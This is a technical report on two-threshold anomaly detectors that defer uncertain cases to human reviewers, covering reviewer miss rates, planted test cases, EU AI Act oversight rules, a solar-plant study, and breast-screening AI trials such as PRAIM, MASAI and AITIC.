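Simply making people wait before they answer does not solve the problem of missed rare targets, according to earlier experiments reviewed in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Extra time is more likely to help if reviewers can use it to get new information, for example by taking a second sensor reading or calling the customer.

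**Planted test cases.** Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell the screener immediately afterwards that the weapon was planted. Becker and colleagues tested a similar idea with people searching for letters on a screen. In one experiment, mixing 50 planted targets into 150 ordinary trials raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms.

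The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When people searched for two letters and only one appeared in the planted trials, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that was planted more often. Planted cases may therefore help reviewers find known kinds of anomaly but are unlikely to help them find kinds nobody has anticipated.

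Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven remedies tested earlier. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that using planted cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people read each image.

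Planted cases can also be used to measure how often reviewers miss anomalies. If reviewers miss 10 of 100 planted anomalies, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate is about 5% to 18%, with the upper end just under the 19% limit. The estimate is valid only if the planted anomalies are as hard to recognise as the real ones in the queue, because easier ones would make reviewers look better than they are.

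Suppose a second reviewer also reads every deferred case, and the system flags a case if either reviewer does. If each reviewer misses 30% of anomalies and their errors are independent, together they miss 9%, which reduces total misses in the worked example from 92 to 44. The number of readings doubles, and if each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, the reviewers' false alarms nearly double too, from about 740 to 1,440.

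In practice, two reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because some anomalies are hard for everyone. If both reviewers miss the same cases, the second reading finds nothing new. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the effect of rarity and another in which it did not. Letting the second reviewer see the first one's decision would make their errors even more alike.

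### What to record, and why reviewed cases are not enough

For each decision, the operator should record the score, the thresholds and detector version in use, what the reviewer saw, how long the review took, and the true outcome if it later emerges. The operator should also record whether the reviewer received the case because it was deferred, triggered an alarm, was picked for a random check or was planted. Without that information, planted anomalies could enter the training data as real ones, and nobody could correct for how the system selected the cases.

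That selection biases a detector retrained only on reviewed cases, because those cases include no anomalies that score below the band. Treating every unreviewed input as normal worsens the bias. In the earlier example of a new kind of anomaly, retraining would use the 168 anomalies that the detector labelled normal as examples of normal behaviour. Reviewers' mistakes also enter the training data, so a detector can learn to miss the same anomalies as the reviewers.

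Resetting the thresholds from these records also lets misses accumulate. Suppose reviewers make no mistakes, people confirm every alarm, and the operator periodically resets the lower threshold so that it would miss 2.3% of the recorded anomalies. No recorded anomaly scores below 1.0, because nobody reviewed inputs with those scores, so the first reset raises the threshold to about 1.30. The next set of records contains only anomalies that score above 1.30, so the second reset raises it to 1.50. Actual misses rise from 23 to 45 and then to 67 per 100,000 inputs, while the miss rate calculated from the records is 2.3% each time. After two resets, the system misses as many anomalies as the single threshold did.

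Random checks of inputs labelled normal can correct this if the operator knows each input's chance of selection. When estimating error rates or retraining the detector, the operator then counts an input that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection as 50 inputs. The operator can also check some score ranges more often than others. In the worked example, about 17 of the 23 misses score between 0.5 and 1.0, where roughly one input in 900 is an anomaly, compared with one in 3,700 among all inputs labelled normal. Checking that range more often finds known kinds of anomaly faster, but some checks still have to cover the lowest scores, where a new kind may appear.

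### The legal duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

These rules do not apply yet. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October of that year. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products.

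Article 14 describes automation bias as relying too much on a system's output. But the clinicians missed more conditions when the AI withheld its prediction, when they had no output to rely on. Training based only on Article 14's description would therefore leave out the error most relevant to deferred cases.

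## Evidence from use: solar plants and breast screening

Detectors with two thresholds have run on months of images from two solar power plants and on breast X-rays (mammograms) from several hundred thousand women. The solar plants provide evidence only about the detector, while breast screening also provides evidence about the radiologists who receive the detector's cases, because screening programmes record their decisions and which women later turn out to have cancer.

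### Two solar plants

Estievenart and colleagues used 16,343 infrared images from solar plant A and 15,181 from plant B. Their detector estimates how probable each image is given the previous 30, and its anomaly score is the surprisal, the negative log of that probability. On test data, it ranked an anomalous image above a normal one 94.3% of the time at plant A and 91.9% at plant B. The best of four other detectors did so 89.8% of the time at plant A and 84.2% at plant B.

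The researchers set the thresholds with xLTT, their test of threshold pairs on labelled examples. They used the false positive rate as the risk and set both α and δ to 0.1. They then applied the thresholds to five months of images from plant A and six months of images from plant B. The false positive rate stayed under control, the detector rarely abstained, and the results closely matched those on the test data. In tests with several values of α, thresholds set in the usual ways, such as by maximising F1, did not reliably control the risk.

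A 10% limit is loose for a camera that records an image every one to five minutes. It would allow 12 to 60 false alarms in a ten-hour day, although many of them would probably come from the same few episodes.

A detector that rarely abstains can also miss many anomalies. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous images at plant A follow two bell curves of equal width, with the overlap that the 94.3% figure implies. With ample calibration data, xLTT would meet the 10% limit by abstaining on 3% to 4% of images, but the detector would label 13% of the anomalies as normal.

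The detector did worse at a plant whose images it had not been trained on. Training it on both plants' images worked no better than training it only on images from the plant where it was tested. Heat flows in opposite directions in the two plants' images, which may explain part of the difference. A company that adds a third plant will therefore probably need to label new images and train a new model.

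Estievenart and colleagues did not measure what experts did with the deferred images, so the results cannot show whether deferral improved maintenance. The real images are confidential, which prevents outsiders from checking the main results. Outsiders can still test the method on simulated images that the researchers released. On these, a smaller version of the detector ranked anomalies above normal images 75% of the time for plant A and 88% for plant B.

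### Replaying past mammograms

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either sees something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. About six women in 1,000 receive a cancer diagnosis as a result.

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed an abstention band, which they called decision referral. Their AI model scores each examination from 0 to 1, and those that score between a lower and an upper threshold go to a radiologist. In the main version, 3% of the cancers in the validation data scored below the lower threshold and 2% of the normal examinations scored above the upper one.

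The researchers used 82,851 past examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of normal examinations labelled normal. The percentages in the first column show where the thresholds lay on the validation data.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly triaged as normal |
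|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone, one threshold | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Band with 5% of cancers below and 1% of normals above | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Band with 3% of cancers below and 2% of normals above | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Band with 1% of cancers below and 3% of normals above | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The AI alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than a radiologist. With the main band, it raised the radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0. Among 100,000 women, 600 of them with cancer, a single radiologist would miss about 61 cancers instead of 77 and raise about 5,670 false alarms instead of 6,560.

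The AI could help the radiologists in this way, despite being the weaker reader overall, because its mistakes were concentrated in the middle of the scale. It ranked a cancer above a normal examination 95% of the time overall and 98% outside the band, where it did better than the radiologists.

The replay depends on several assumptions:

- The radiologist accepts every label the AI gives outside the band, including the wrong ones. The proposed product would let the radiologist overrule it.
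- Radiologists judge the referred examinations exactly as they did originally, when they were reading every examination without AI.
- The only cancers that count are those that screening found. The researchers left out cancers that came to light between screening rounds.

The last assumption limits the result most. The data include only cancers that screening had found, so two readers together have a sensitivity of 100% by definition. Whenever decision referral added a cancer to one reader's total, the other reader had already caught it, so the replay cannot show that the programme as a whole would find more cancers. Vara, which developed the AI, also funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

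The AI in this replay was inferior, but that is not true of every later system. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) report in *ESR Essentials* that AI alone was noninferior to two radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective Swedish study. Noninferior means that any shortfall was within a margin fixed in advance.

*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes another simulation, in which the AI labelled exams with low scores normal and also recalled women with high scores directly. Radiologists read only the exams with scores in between. Their workload fell by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%, with noninferior sensitivity.

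### PRAIM: the same design in daily use

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Their study, PRAIM, used Vara's commercial software, which keeps the two thresholds but leaves every decision to people. The software tags examinations below the lower threshold as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If the radiologist judges an examination above the upper threshold unsuspicious, the software then shows an alert with the suspicious area marked, which Vara calls the safety net. Examinations between the thresholds get no tag or alert.

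The company had used past data to set the thresholds so that the system would tag 60% of examinations as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In use, it tagged 56.7% as normal and triggered the safety net for 1.5%, even though the company updated the AI models three times during the study.

The researchers placed an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the software. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 2.5% lower in the AI group, a difference that chance could explain.

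The results needed adjustment because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the normal tag before choosing. Some read the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. As a result, the control group had more of the suspicious examinations, and therefore more cancers, than it would have had under a random split.

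Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They estimated each examination's chance of being read with AI, based on its readers and on whether it had a normal tag. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it. If a pair of radiologists used the AI viewer for nearly every examination, their AI readings counted for little, because there were almost no readings without AI to compare them with.

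The adjustment changed the results considerably. Before it, the detection rate was only 8% higher in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 against 6.0), and the recall rate was 16% higher. The researchers checked for bias by repeating the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, and found a difference of 0.8%. That is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could not rule out a bias about half the size of the main effect.

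The adjusted increase also consisted largely of early-stage disease. Of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but this increase was not statistically significant. Eisemann and colleagues say two to three years of follow-up will be needed to learn how many of the additional diagnoses prevented a later, more serious cancer.

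**The safety net.** The counts for the AI group show how radiologists responded to a confident alert:

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Score above the upper threshold | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged it unsuspicious, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

These 204 cancers were 12% of those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them, though the second reader might have flagged some of them. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 160 examinations overall.

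The replay assumed that radiologists would accept every alert, but in practice they rejected 52%. Nobody yet knows how many of those 1,156 women had cancer, so it is unclear how many women the radiologists spared unnecessary tests or how many more cancers the safety net could have found.

Radiologists also overruled the AI on some examinations it had tagged normal. They sent 8,032 of the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about seven in the AI group as a whole.

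In the control group, where neither reader used the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had classed as normal. That is about one in 4,300, compared with about one in 7,700 in the AI group. Automation bias could explain the gap if the tag made radiologists less watchful. However, radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women (1.2% against 1.1%), which does not suggest that they were dismissing tagged examinations. Chance is also a plausible explanation because the numbers are small, and the groups were not randomized.

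*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a small experiment in which ten British screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the effect in routine screening may be smaller.

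The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations with a normal tag, 30 seconds for those between the thresholds and 99 seconds for those that triggered the safety net. Obviously normal mammograms are quick to read even without a tag, and the researchers could measure times only in the AI viewer, so they cannot say how much time the tags saved.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate would have been 15.0% lower. Radiologists would have read 56.7% fewer examinations, but their reading time would have fallen by only about 43%, because tagged examinations took 39 seconds to read on average and the others took 67 seconds.

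The programme would have missed the 20 cancers if radiologists had not read the tagged examinations. With two readings of 39 seconds per examination, they spent roughly 170 hours on tagged examinations for each cancer found. A screening programme short of radiologists might find more cancers by using those hours elsewhere.

The calculation assumes that radiologists would have judged the remaining examinations in the same way, even though their queue would have contained about 16 cancers per 1,000 examinations instead of six. The experiments on rare targets suggest that the higher rate might make radiologists more alert, in which case the calculation understates the benefit.

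### MASAI: a randomised trial

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided the problem of readers' choice by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

Unlike decision referral, the trial used AI scores to set how many radiologists read each examination. Examinations with low scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two, with suspicious areas marked. The AI never decided alone, so in effect it deferred every case. The number of readings fell by 44%, which implies that nearly nine in ten examinations had only one reader.

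The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This rate is the closest thing in screening to a direct count of misses, because interval cancers are found whether or not anyone rereads the original images. PRAIM has not yet reported them, and Leibig and colleagues left them out of their replay.

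| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Total | 7.95 | 6.76 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would count as noninferior, so AI-supported screening passed narrowly, with an upper limit of 18%. The difference between the groups could easily have arisen by chance, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

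Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total in the table. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the additional cancers found at screening would alone have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Finding these cancers raises sensitivity even though some of them might never have caused illness.

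Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have started with about the same rate of cancer. Yet doctors diagnosed about 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group over the whole period. Without AI support, these extra cancers would either have surfaced later or never have surfaced. Lund University describes the cancers found with AI support as mostly small and invasive, with no spread to the lymph nodes, which fits earlier detection. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

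MASAI also helps in judging PRAIM. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, and found 22% higher detection with AI. Across three randomised or paired trials, the increase was 13%, with a confidence interval from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. They warn that confounding would produce a larger increase in the non-randomised studies. But MASAI, which was randomised, found a 29% increase, larger than the non-randomised average, so confounding is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

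Ciurescu and colleagues also found that AI's performance varies widely from place to place. From 14 studies, they estimate that in a new study, AI alone would rank a cancer above a normal examination somewhere between 73% and 96% of the time. They conclude that each programme must validate the software on its own data before using it. The drop in performance between the two solar plants supports the same conclusion.

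### When nobody reads the normals

In MASAI and PRAIM, at least one radiologist read every examination. In a Spanish trial called AITIC, Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested a rule with a true lower threshold. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the Transpara software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. The AI strategy labelled examinations that scored 1 to 7 as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read those that scored 8 to 10. The rule had no upper threshold for recalling women automatically.

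The researchers applied both this strategy and standard double reading to the examinations of 31,301 women screened in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. Two radiologists therefore still read every examination, which protected the women. Their readings also showed directly which cancers, among those radiologists could find, were in the examinations that the first strategy left unread.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
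|---|---|---|
| Examinations nobody read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Radiologists' readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| False positive rate | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy reduced readings by 63.6% and found 15% more cancers. However, the recall rate rose by 14.8%, exceeding the 5% limit the researchers had set for noninferiority. Allegretto writes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that recall was noninferior, which does not fit a rise of this size. There were about 220 more recalls and 30 more cancers detected, or roughly seven recalls per additional cancer, about the same ratio as under standard reading.

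The two strategies together found 252 cancers. The AI strategy missed 24 of them and standard reading missed 54. Eleven of the 24 were in examinations that nobody read. The other 13 were in examinations that scored 8 or above and went to two radiologists, so within the AI strategy, slightly more of the known cancers were missed by radiologists than through automatic labelling.

All 228 cancers that the AI strategy found came from the 11,384 examinations that radiologists read. The gain in detection must therefore have come from the AI's support during reading, from the higher share of cancers among the examinations they read, or from both. Leaving the other examinations unread saved nearly 40,000 readings but missed 11 known cancers, so a programme with enough radiologists might find more cancers by reading everything with AI support.

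About one in 1,800 of the unread examinations contained a known cancer. By the earlier cost rule, leaving them unread therefore made sense on average only if missing a cancer is less than about 1,800 times as bad as doing a double reading. Examinations that scored 7 were probably more likely to contain a cancer than those that scored 1, so the threshold could be too high even if leaving the whole group unread made sense on average.

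Nine of the 11 unread cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast from X-rays taken at several angles. The other two were in women who had ordinary digital mammograms. The table compares these results with PRAIM's. Its two Spanish rows use the workload reductions that Allegretto reports for each type of imaging.

| Examinations the AI classed as normal | Number | Cancers radiologists found | One cancer in |
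|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, AI group | 154,891 | 20 | 7,700 |
| PRAIM, control group | 107,164 | 25 | 4,300 |
| AITIC, mammography | about 10,800 | 2 | 5,400 |
| AITIC, tomosynthesis | about 9,100 | 9 | 1,000 |

The difference between the two types of imaging is uncertain because there were so few cancers, but nine or more of the 11 would fall in tomosynthesis by chance only about 2% of the time. The AI strategy also hardly changed detection with tomosynthesis, whereas it found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women with ordinary mammography. A programme that uses both should therefore set a separate lower threshold for each.

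Norwegian evidence on tomosynthesis is more favourable. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a replay of 30,724 examinations in which sending only the high-scoring ones to radiologists would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Like Leibig and colleagues' replay, this one could not test how radiologists would behave when reading only the examinations sent to them.

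The figures in the table are also minimum counts, since they leave out any cancer that the AI classed as normal and the radiologists overlooked. Interval cancers in AITIC cannot provide the missing number, because every woman went through both strategies and a later cancer would count against both.

Elías-Cabot and colleagues say that using such a rule in practice would require automated checks of image quality and continuous surveillance of the AI's performance, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. Surveillance would be difficult for a programme of Córdoba's size, because a random tenth of its 19,917 unread examinations would contain about one cancer, or about two if the AI became twice as likely to miss cancers. A national programme with 600,000 unread examinations a year could detect the same change,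 because a 10% sample would contain about 66 cancers instead of 33. Interval cancers would eventually reveal the problem in either case, but some take two years to appear.

Professional guidance is more cautious than the trial results. Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, treat AI as an optional aid that a radiologist may always overrule. They think it could at least partly replace one of two readers in mammography if closely monitored, but see too little evidence to recommend it for tomosynthesis. They wrote before the final MASAI results and AITIC appeared.

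England has since begun a larger trial, EDITH, which aims to include nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts the cost at £10 million over three years. Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026) reports that researchers at 30 sites will test whether AI can replace the second of two human readers. A human will still read every examination, so the trial will not test what happens when nobody reads those that the AI classifies as normal.
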